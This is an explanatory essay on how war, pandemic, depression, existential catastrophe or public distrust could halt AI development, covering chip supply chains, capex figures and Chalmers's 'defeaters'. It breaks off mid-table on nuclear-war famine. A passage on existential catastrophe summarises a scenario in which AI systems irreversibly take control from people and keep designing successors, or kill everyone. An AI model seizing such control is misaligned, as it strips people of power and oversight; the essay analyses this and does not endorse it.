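# Societal collapse, existential catastrophe and public distrust as possible causes of a halt to AI development

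## What would count as a halt to AI development, and what could cause one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) development means building computer systems that can do more of people's mental work than earlier systems could. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable systems, known as frontier systems. Much of the debate about how long their progress will last concerns technical limits, such as whether present methods will stop producing gains. But AI development could also stop for nontechnical reasons. A war or an economic collapse could destroy the chips, power and money it needs, or a public that distrusted AI could withdraw its permission and funding. How likely a halt is depends a good deal on how one defines it.

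### Slowdown, pause, halt and permanent end

A slowdown is continued development at a lower rate than the earlier trend. This would happen if, for example, the large cloud companies cut their budgets for new data centres and the next generation of AI models arrived a year late. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the largest AI cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months (PYMNTS Intelligence, *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 2026). After such a cut, companies would still train new systems, but they would train fewer of them or train them later.

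A pause is a deliberate and temporary stop, by a company or a government, that leaves the means to resume intact. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not agree. If they had, they would still have had the staff, chips and money to resume afterwards.

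A halt is an end, lasting years or longer, to the development of more capable AI systems, whether or not existing systems stay in use. Suppose a war destroyed the factories that make the most advanced chips, and rebuilding them took ten years. Development would halt, but hospitals and offices might keep using the AI models they already had, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training a better one.

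A permanent end is a halt after which AI development never resumes. Human extinction is the clearest example. A worldwide ban that every later generation upheld would be another, though the people living under it could never be sure it was permanent.

A pause can become a halt, and the working life of the equipment gives a rough idea of when. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its quarterly spending on technical infrastructure had gone to servers and networking equipment, with useful lives of six years, and the rest to data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. The commentator Charles Fitzgerald (2026) reproduces the statement in *Follow the CAPEX*. These are accounting lives, and servers can last longer. A laboratory that stopped for six weeks would resume with the same machines and people, but after six years its buildings would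 be sound, its servers would be old, and many of its engineers would have found other work.

### What frontier AI development consumes

Building a frontier system takes six things, and a halt would require cutting off at least one of them everywhere the work could continue.

- Leading-edge chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.
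- Electricity. The power capacity of AI data centres has reached 29.6 gigawatts by the same survey's estimate, about what the state of New York draws at its peak.
- Data centres, the buildings that hold the chips together with their cooling and their network connections. These last much longer than the chips inside them.
- Skilled people, who design the models and the chips and keep both running. They can move between countries, and Stanford HAI finds that the ability of the United States to attract them is declining.
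- Capital, to pay for everything above before any revenue comes in.
- Legal and social permission. A data centre needs planning consent and a grid connection, a developer needs laws that allow it to train and sell its models, and both need neighbours, employees and customers who will put up with them.

Capital is the easiest of the six to measure. AI investment, the money people commit to AI research, chips, data centres and companies, has grown very fast since 2024. There are two common ways to count it.

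One way to measure the resources going into AI is to add up deals. Stanford HAI counts the money that flows into AI companies through mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private financing and public share offerings. The worldwide total rose 130%, from $253.0 billion in 2024 to $581.7 billion in 2025. Private financing made up $344.7 billion of the 2025 total, and companies in the United States received $285.9 billion of that, 23 times as much as companies in China. (This somewhat overstates the US lead, because it leaves out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.) The deal total overstates the new resources going into AI, because it includes $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions in 2025, which change who owns companies but don't necessarily add any chips to the world's stock.

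The other way is to count capital expenditure (capex), which is what companies spend on long-lived equipment and buildings. By Fitzgerald's tally, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% of their total for 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Their forecasts for 2026 add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, nearly three times the 2024 total. Chang (2026) gives the same ratio in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives a higher figure for 2026, as much as $828 billion, but for five companies. The fifth is presumably Oracle, which expects capex of $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year, according to IBTimes' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Most, but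 not all, of the four companies' capex goes to AI.

The deal total and the capex total shouldn't be added together, because the same dollar can appear in both. An AI company raises money from investors and pays some of it to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company uses that money to buy servers.

Where the money for AI comes from matters as much to the possibility of a halt as how much there is. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026, double the amount a year earlier, while their operations generated $542.9 billion in cash. Their spending had not exceeded their operating cash since 2011, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). The difference is small, and PYMNTS Intelligence points out that drawing on reserves or raising money is not in itself a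 sign of strain. But a company that borrows to fund the build-out has to persuade lenders as well as its own managers and board.

Existing contracts make a slowdown in spending harder. At the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald, Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. A company cannot drop commitments of that size just because its shareholders are nervous. The companies have also told investors to expect higher capex in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely. Demand from customers seems steady too. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies in the middle of 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget. So in late 2026 investors were forecasting a slowdown in spending, but it had not yet begun.

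### Chalmers's argument and its escape clause

Long before companies spent on this scale, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, worked out a vocabulary for the ways in which AI development might fail to run its course. His subject was the intelligence explosion, the idea that machines able to design better machines would lead quickly to systems far beyond human ability. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

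1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow in the same way and on the same condition.
4. Absent defeaters, then, the world will have superintelligence before too long.

Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the next step, he argues that whatever method produces AI will probably be one that engineers can keep improving. The last step relies on the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a more intelligent machine will be better at it. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

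By "defeater," Chalmers means anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. He defined the word narrowly to avoid a problem. If a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, "absent defeaters" would reduce his conclusion to the claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which is just as true of time travel. No evidence could count against that claim, because its defender could attribute every failure to another defeater. Under the narrow definition, Chalmers is therefore claiming that the capacity exists, or will before long, and that could turn out to be false.

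He also describes how the argument could turn out to be wrong. Human intelligence may already be close to the upper limit of what is possible, or people may not be clever enough to build anything cleverer than themselves. Returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation of machines yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. Or machines might keep getting better at designing machines without improving at much else that people care about. None of these is a defeater, so the escape clause would not cover it and the argument would simply be wrong. The distinction between a nuclear war, which is a defeater, and a technical plateau, which is not, also separates the causes at issue here from the ordinary question of whether AI methods will keep working.

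Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds, motivational and situational. He reasons in a footnote that someone who has the capacity to do something, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. If they have the capacity and still do not do it, either the motivation or the circumstances must have been lacking.

Situational defeaters include disasters and resource shortages. Chalmers mentions nuclear war, which could set technological capacity back enormously, and an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology ("gray goo"). He allows that artificial systems might themselves cause such a disaster. Shortages worry him less. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last through many generations of AI+, and he takes a similar view of money.

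Motivational defeaters include disinclination and active prevention. Most people might stop wanting to create AI as the prospect came closer, or governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems might be unwilling to build successors, either because people had designed them that way or because they judged that successors would not be in their interest. Chalmers doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely, and illustrates why with a conversation at West Point, the American military academy. He asked cadets and staff whether the United States might try to prevent the creation of AI because of its dangers. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power created AI first.

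Even so, Chalmers's own opinion is that the most likely defeaters are motivational, though he adds that it is far from obvious that there will be any defeaters. The paper gives no estimate of the chance of a disaster to compare with the chance of a change of heart, and the West Point conversation, if anything, is evidence against his view.

This judgement also reflects its date. In 2010 Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. A war can do only limited damage to a search for ideas. The industry now puts more than $200 billion a quarter into buildings and machines, so a disaster could destroy much more. This is some reason to give situational defeaters more weight now than he did then.

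Chalmers's "before long" allows for centuries. A war that stopped all AI research for thirty years would clearly be a halt, but it could leave his argument for eventual superintelligence intact if research resumed afterwards. His opinion about the most likely defeater therefore does not carry over directly to the most likely cause of a halt.

### Speed bumps

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) while at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper considers how long the first human-level AI might take and lists four "speed bumps" that could delay it: an end to Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip), the depletion of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination. Societal collapse here means political, economic, technological or natural disasters during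 which science would more or less stall. Disinclination includes active prevention, for instance by a stable worldwide dictatorship.

The last two entries match Chalmers's division closely, since collapse is situational and disinclination is motivational. The other two fit less well. If discoveries become harder to make, researchers may be using their full capacity and getting less for it, which Chalmers counts as diminishing returns, not as a defeater. The end of Moore's law might also be diminishing returns, or it might be a shortage of resources, and he admits that the line between the two is blurry there. The wording also differs from Chalmers's, since "speed bump" suits a slowdown or a temporary halt better than a permanent end.

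Muehlhauser and Salamon report that Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, who responded to Chalmers in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), both think disinclination is the most likely obstacle. They do not give an opinion of their own. The two opinions they report are not independent, because Hutter commented on Chalmers's paper before it was published.

### Where collapse, catastrophe and distrust belong

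Societal collapse, a rapid and lasting loss of a society's institutions, trade and industrial capacity, is a situational defeater. People who still want to build the next AI system cannot do so because the factories have stopped, the grid has failed, or no bank can lend the money.

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dystopia. Extinction and unrecoverable collapse are situational causes of a halt, like lesser disasters. A dystopia is harder to classify. A regime that controlled the whole world and feared any rival power might keep its engineers and chip factories but forbid their use for AI, which would be active prevention. It might equally well push AI development as hard as it could, in which case there would be no halt.

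Public distrust is a widespread belief that AI, or those who build and govern it, will do harm or cannot be relied on. It can cause a halt only by motivating people to act. Voters and legislators might pass a ban, councils might refuse a data centre, engineers might resign, and savers might move their money elsewhere.

Money is hard to classify, and Chalmers lists it both as a resource that might run short and as a means of prevention. For a laboratory that has lost its funding, the loss is a circumstance, but for the society around it, the money still exists and its owners have chosen to spend it elsewhere. Spending figures alone don't show whether a cut came from circumstance or choice. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. This was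 a tiny situational shortfall, since the company was willing to spend the money. If its investors had insisted on the same $5 billion cut because they distrusted AI, the forecast would have looked the same.

A more useful test is whether the people who stopped developing AI could start again if they changed their minds. After a societal collapse they could not, at least until somebody had rebuilt the factories and trained the engineers. Public distrust leaves the factories and engineers in place, so a halt caused by distrust lasts only as long as people in every country that could develop AI keep choosing not to. A disaster may also turn the public against AI, and the mere expectation of one may lead investors to hold back.

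## How would a war, a pandemic or a depression cut off AI development?

Leading-edge chips would be the easiest input to AI development for a disaster to cut off, because very few factories can make them and a new factory takes years to build. A war could destroy or isolate those factories, a pandemic could keep their workers at home, and a depression could leave their customers unable to pay. The damage to AI development would depend on which part of the supply chain failed and for how long.

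### From the lithography machine to the data centre

American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips but have no factories to make them. A chip factory, called a fab, uses a lithography machine to project the design onto a disc of silicon with light. The finest patterns need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and it ships a few dozen a year. If ASML stopped, fabs could keep making chips on their existing machines until parts wore out, so the loss would hold up new fabs before it affected the supply of chips.

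Fabrication is the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the foundry market, the business of making chips to other companies' designs, at 72.5%. Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%. IDC (2026) expects TSMC to have 44% this year, but of a wider market that includes packaging firms and companies that make their own chips.

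Both figures understate TSMC's near-monopoly on leading AI chips, because they include cheap chips for cars and televisions. SMIC also makes AI chips, for Huawei, but they are less advanced. Intel and Samsung do have the technology, and both brought chips made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, to market in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those were laptop and phone chips, and both companies have far less capacity than TSMC.

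An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Nearly all of it is made by two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron. The two Korean companies produce about two-thirds of the world's memory of all kinds, according to the consultancy GlobalData, as reported in IT-Online's *Hormuz a tech chokepoint that heightens semiconductor, AI infrastructure risks* (2026).

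Packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a single base. AI chips are usually packaged with TSMC's own method, CoWoS. IDC puts TSMC's capacity target at 125,000 wafers a month for CoWoS and 165,000 for 3-nanometre fabrication. A fab abroad doesn't by itself remove the dependence on Taiwan. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Arizona-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, it still had to cross the Pacific for packaging.

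The packaged chips go into servers, which go into data centres. A processor is useless for AI without memory and packaging, so the scarcest part limits how many servers can be built, and spending more on the other parts doesn't help. Losing South Korea would stop most production of AI servers, though Micron could supply some memory. Losing Taiwan would be worse, since it has both the fabs and most of the packaging.

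### The Gulf war of 2026

A war has already hit chip inputs, energy and data centres at the same time. In late February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones, and the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, effectively closed.

Chipmakers' immediate worry was helium, which fabs use to carry heat away from wafers and which has no affordable substitute. Neon might cost 10,000 times as much, a physicist says in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). About a third of the world's helium came from Qatar, and the closure trapped it in the Gulf. Then in March, Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the gas complex that produces it. The Qataris said fully restoring the complex would take at least three years, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

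Taiwan looked badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). About 200 of the special containers that carry helium were stuck in the strait when the war began, according to *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026). China made matters worse on July 10 by temporarily banning its own helium exports. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets this as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption.

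Yet the fabs kept running. A chemist whom Marketplace interviewed in November had not heard of any company shutting a plant, and SK Hynix said there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it. TSMC's profit for July to September was a record, up 68.7% from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

Chipmakers got through partly by drawing on stocks and partly by finding other sellers. Taiwan had chosen to rely on one country for helium, but others produced it too. The United States produced about 43% of the world's helium in 2025, and its share of Taiwan's purchases of helium and similar gases rose from under 4% that year to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單* (聯合新聞網). *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea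 and Japan* (Wang, 2026) describes the same shift across the region. Spot prices tripled, but helium is a small part of what a chip costs, so chipmakers could also outbid other users, as Small had predicted in March.

It is less clear how long this can go on. CBS News reports that American helium exports have risen 70% since the war began but cannot make up the shortfall indefinitely. A consultant in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) thinks the shortage would probably end at once if the strait reopened. That is hard to reconcile with three years of repairs at Ras Laffan, unless partial production would be enough to end the shortage.

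The energy shock followed a similar course. A fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) trade passes through the strait, and Taiwan depends on LNG for much of its power, as Tom's Hardware's *The ongoing Strait of Hormuz blockage* warned in March. European gas prices rose more than 60% within weeks. But TSMC's sales kept growing through September, so it evidently had enough electricity.

Data centres did worse. On March 1 drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites, two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, calls this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS divides each region into separate zones so customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones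 in the UAE, and a second zone in Bahrain failed in April. By September AWS had given up on restoring access in Bahrain and in one of the UAE zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most Bahrain customers had moved their work elsewhere by April, but some data is permanently lost, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

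The outages hit banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing app, but had little effect on frontier AI because the largest training sites are in the United States. Their main effect on AI may be to change how future data centres are built. The UAE is reconsidering its plans for a major AI data centre, and The Times of Israel lists dispersed sites, underground construction and blast protection among the options, all of which add cost and construction time.

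### A blockade or invasion of Taiwan

In the Gulf, buyers lost a third of the supply of a commodity that other countries also produce. A war over Taiwan would remove most of the world's capacity to make AI chips, and no other supplier has spare fabs to replace it.

A blockade of Taiwan could stop chip production even if no fab were hit. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes 26 war games of a Chinese blockade. Energy was Taiwan's weakest point. The island imports nearly all its fuel, and its stock of natural gas, which generates more than 40% of its electricity, would last about ten days. The government would then have to ration power, and fabs use a great deal of it. Even a short power cut can ruin the wafers in progress. Even in peacetime, Samsung's fab in Austin,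 Texas, took more than a month to return to normal after a winter storm cut off its power in February 2021.

Exports of finished chips would also stop, because most of them leave Taiwan by air. TSMC held 82 days of inventory at the end of September 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report of the company's call with investors. Much of that was presumably half-finished wafers, which would be stuck on the island. Server makers elsewhere could keep assembling machines only until their chips ran out, probably within a few months.

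An invasion would do more lasting damage. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), an earlier CSIS study by the same researchers, reports the results of 24 war games of a Chinese invasion. In most games Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the invasion, but the fighting left the island without electricity or basic services. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that even fabs captured intact would be inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers of materials, spare parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States.

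Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, add that even if the fighting never spread, retaliatory sanctions might shut down most of the world's AI chip production. They give war a 30% chance of delaying transformative AGI past 2043, assuming everything else goes well.

In the meantime, most existing AI services would carry on. The chips in American data centres would still run, their owners would still have electricity, and the engineers who design models and chips would still be working. Laboratories could train new models by diverting chips from paying customers. Chinese developers would lose whatever they got from TSMC, but they would keep SMIC, at least as long as it could get parts for its foreign machines. So even a total loss of Taiwan would not immediately meet the definition of a halt. Whether it led to one would depend on how long the supply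 of chips, the main input, stayed frozen.

The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chipmakers, estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's foundries elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. That is between five and six times TSMC's 2026 capital budget, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) gives as $60 billion to $64 billion. But it is only about half of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend this year. If their finances survived the war, the main obstacle would be a shortage of machines and experienced people rather than money.

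The replacement effort would start with the fabs that TSMC already has abroad. Its first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. TSMC has finished the building for a second, which should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, and a fab in Japan should start making them in 2028, according to 张. TSMC announced the second Arizona fab in December 2022, so getting from announcement to production will have taken nearly five years, even with the company's headquarters and suppliers intact. A government could speed this up by waiving permits, paying for round-the-clock construction and claiming the machines that TSMC had ordered for Taiwan. Even so, three years looks like a minimum for replacing most of the lost output, and five seems more likely.

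TSMC is also moving production abroad more slowly than headlines about Arizona suggest. 张 reports that the company will build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six overseas, and that it is expanding 2-nanometre production in the Taiwanese cities of Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. If a war began in 2028, most of the world's leading-edge chipmaking capacity would still be in Taiwan.

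The same war would also damage the economy that pays for AI. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's annual output, and that a blockade alone would cost 5% in its first year. By comparison, world output fell by about 3% in 2020, the first year of COVID-19. The risks of war and depression are therefore linked, and AI companies could lose their chips and their investors in the same month.

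### How far behind would development fall?

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and companies plan to double this every year, adding 100 units in the first year and 200 in the second, for a total of 400. If new supply falls by 80%, they add only 20 and then 40, for a total of 160. On the original plan they would have had 160 units after about 0.7 years (log₂ 1.6 = 0.68), so after two years they are about 1.3 years behind.

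| New supply over two years | Stock after two years | Years behind plan |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives as planned | 400 | 0 |
| Falls by 50% | 250 | 0.7 |
| Falls by 80% | 160 | 1.3 |
| Falls by 80%, and 10% of chips fail each year | 139 | 1.5 |
| Stops completely | 100 | 2.0 |

The delay is shorter than an 80% loss might suggest, because rapid growth can make up a large shortfall in chips quickly. But the calculation is only illustrative and omits several important factors.

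The basic version ignores chip failures. In 54 days of training its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in their memory, according to its 2024 paper on the models. If each had meant a dead chip, the failure rate would have been about 9% a year. Many of these faults are repairable, so the 10% in the table is somewhat pessimistic, at least while the chips are fairly new.

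It also ignores gains in efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If it halves only once a year, then after two years 160 units do what 640 would have done at the start. Effective computing power has then grown about 2.5-fold a year instead of the planned fourfold, which counts as a slowdown. Even yearly halving may be too optimistic, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips.

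Recovery time matters most. The 80% case assumes that surviving fabs keep expanding and always deliver a fifth of a growing plan, so the delay levels off at about 2.3 years, however long the shortage lasts. If the surviving fabs cannot expand and so deliver only 20 units every year, the stock after five years is 200, which the companies had planned to reach after one year. They are then four years behind and fall almost another year behind every year. A war over Taiwan would be far more serious for AI if it also kept ASML's machines from reaching new fabs.

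### Could a war speed up AI development?

Wars also make governments spend more on new technology. In the Second World War, the American government paid for the atomic bomb, radar, and ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found that the places and technologies that got more of the government's wartime research money produced more patents for decades afterwards. A government that thought AI might decide a war would have a strong reason to fund it, and would be less patient with objections to new data centres.

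Wartime governments have also replaced lost supplies quickly. In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations that had supplied about 90% of America's natural rubber. According to the American Chemical Society's history, the country made 231 tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber in 1941 and about 70,000 tons a month in 1945. The expansion took about three years, roughly the minimum estimate for replacing Taiwan's foundries. But chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber, and American firms could build the plants themselves. A fab needs equipment from several countries, some of it made by only one company.

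Military spending can also come at the expense of other work. The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war, because firms had to switch suddenly to products they had never made and struggled with shortages of materials. In 2026 there are early signs that weapons production is competing with AI development for materials. According to CBS News, the Pentagon has asked some contractors to quadruple their capacity to make certain weapons, which also need helium and electronics. An army might also commandeer AI chips to run the models it already has, which would leave fewer chips for training better models.

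Whether a war speeds up AI therefore depends a lot on where it takes place. In the 1940s America's laboratories and factories were an ocean away from the fighting, and in 2026 the Gulf war did not damage the fabs, and AI spending doubled. In a war over Taiwan, more spending would not help at least for the first few years, because nobody could make the missing chips. After that, government money would probably shorten the delay. Fear of such a war has already prompted some of this spending. The United States passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 partly to reduce its dependence on Taiwan, and the act helped pay for the Arizona fabs.

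### What COVID-19 did to chips and AI investment

A pandemic leaves machines intact but can leave too few people to run them. Governments may also close borders, which would keep out the visiting engineers that chip fabs rely on to install and repair equipment.

AI development came through COVID-19, the obvious test case, with little difficulty. Chip production rose during the pandemic, and worldwide chip sales grew by about 6.5% in 2020 and by 26% in 2021, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. The chip shortage in those years came from demand. Carmakers cancelled orders in the spring of 2020, people stuck at home bought laptops and games consoles, and by the time car sales recovered, chip factories had given the carmakers' production slots to other customers. The US Department of Commerce found that the typical buyer's stock of key chips fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to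 under five in 2021. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would lose production of 7.7 million vehicles in 2021.

AI companies did well during the COVID-19 pandemic. Stanford's AI Index for 2021 counted $67.9 billion of investment in AI in 2020, 40% more than in 2019. Most of the increase came from mergers and acquisitions, but private investment also rose, by 9.3%. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the financial year that began in late January 2020, partly because of an acquisition. OpenAI released GPT-3, the forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, during the pandemic's first wave.

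AI development might not survive a pandemic worse than COVID-19, which killed a small percentage of the people it infected, most of them past working age. COVID-19 also largely missed Taiwan, the most important place for chipmaking. Taiwan closed its borders early and recorded only about 800 cases and seven deaths in 2020, and TSMC's revenue grew by 31% in dollars that year. If a virus killed a tenth of working-age adults and spread to Taiwan and South Korea, frightened staff might stay away from the fabs, and nobody has evidence on whether the fabs could run without them. Existing data centres would keep running longer because they need few people on site, but they still depend on a working grid.

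### What the Great Depression did to invention

A depression leaves the machines and the people in place but takes away the funding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect it to delay AI by discouraging investment, and the 1930s seem at first to support this. Real output in the United States fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. Patent applications fell by more than a third over the same years, from nearly 90,000 to under 57,000, and had not recovered by the end of the decade.

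Industrial research, by contrast, grew during the Depression. American manufacturers employed 6,274 scientists and engineers in their laboratories in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940, according to National Research Council surveys cited by Field. DuPont's chemists first made nylon in 1935.

Field built a larger argument on facts like these in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003). He measured total factor productivity, the output per combined unit of labour and capital, which reflects better methods rather than more workers or machines. He found that in the American private economy outside farming, it grew by 2.31% a year from 1929 to 1941, faster than in the 1920s (2.02%) or the long boom from 1948 to 1973 (1.90%). He attributed this to the growth of industrial laboratories and to public spending on roads, which made transport and distribution more efficient.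 By 1941 the economy produced far more than in 1929 with hardly any more private labour or capital.

In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, the economic historians Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) covered more industries and measured the quality of labour more carefully, and they rejected the claim that the 1930s had the century's fastest productivity growth. But they objected only to the ranking, and technology still advanced through the worst depression in modern history.

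Differences in who lost funding help explain why patents fell while laboratory staff grew. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2023) compares parts of the United States that the crisis hit harder with parts it hit less hard. In the harder-hit areas, independent inventors patented much less, mainly because they had lost access to finance, and the decline lasted. Large firms patented more. If AI followed the same pattern, a depression would close many start-ups, and the richest companies would hire their engineers, and perhaps buy their chips, for less.

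But frontier AI costs far more than the research of the 1930s. A chemist at DuPont needed a salary and a laboratory, while an AI researcher needs a share of a data centre that costs billions of dollars. Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, found that bank failures reduced innovation most at firms in capital-intensive industries. Total national innovation held up because enough research firms were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital. AI development has no such protection, since its largest spenders already spend more than their operations bring in and would all have to borrow from the same lenders.

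A depression could therefore cut the growth of computing power as sharply as the loss of Taiwan would, but it would be easier to reverse. The chips already in data centres would still work, so researchers could keep improving their methods, as industrial chemists did in the 1930s. The fabs would still be standing, so new chips could start arriving within months once lenders or governments were willing to pay again.

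## Would AI development resume after a societal collapse or an existential catastrophe?

AI development would probably resume eventually after a societal collapse or an existential catastrophe if enough people survived, but the delay could be anything from a few decades to thousands of years. A societal collapse could destroy chip factories and scatter engineers, whereas after an economic depression both would still be there when funding returned. An existential catastrophe might leave nobody to rebuild the factories or replace the engineers.

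### Which existential catastrophes would end AI development?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. Extinction and unrecoverable collapse would end AI development for good, though the survivors of a collapse could not know whether it was unrecoverable.

AI development might well continue in a permanent dystopia. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) points out that facial recognition lets governments watch people on a scale that was once impossible, and that AI can help them enforce repressive laws and identify protesters. A dictatorship that relied on such systems would have a reason to keep improving them, unless it came to fear them.

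AI development could also continue after an existential catastrophe in which AI systems took control from people. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, with robots for the physical work. They expect people to hand over decisions to such systems because competitors who did so would otherwise outperform them, and they expect the change to be irreversible. The economy would then no longer need human input, and the AI systems could go on building chips and designing successors whether people were extinct or merely powerless.

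Whether AI development would continue after an AI takeover depends on what the machines can do at that point. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy and hardware will not limit them. But if a less capable system killed everyone before robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories, it would soon lose its power supply, and AI development would end.

### How many people would survive a nuclear war?

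Nuclear war is the best-studied possible cause of a worldwide collapse, and more people would probably die of hunger than from the explosions. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out, and block sunlight for years. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), Lili Xia and colleagues used a climate model to calculate how six different amounts of soot would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They then used those results in a crop model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and in a fishery model to estimate the catch.

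The researchers then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war, once its stored food had run out. They assumed that international trade had stopped and that each country gave as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and the others nothing. Four of their six cases show the range:

| War | Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
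|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
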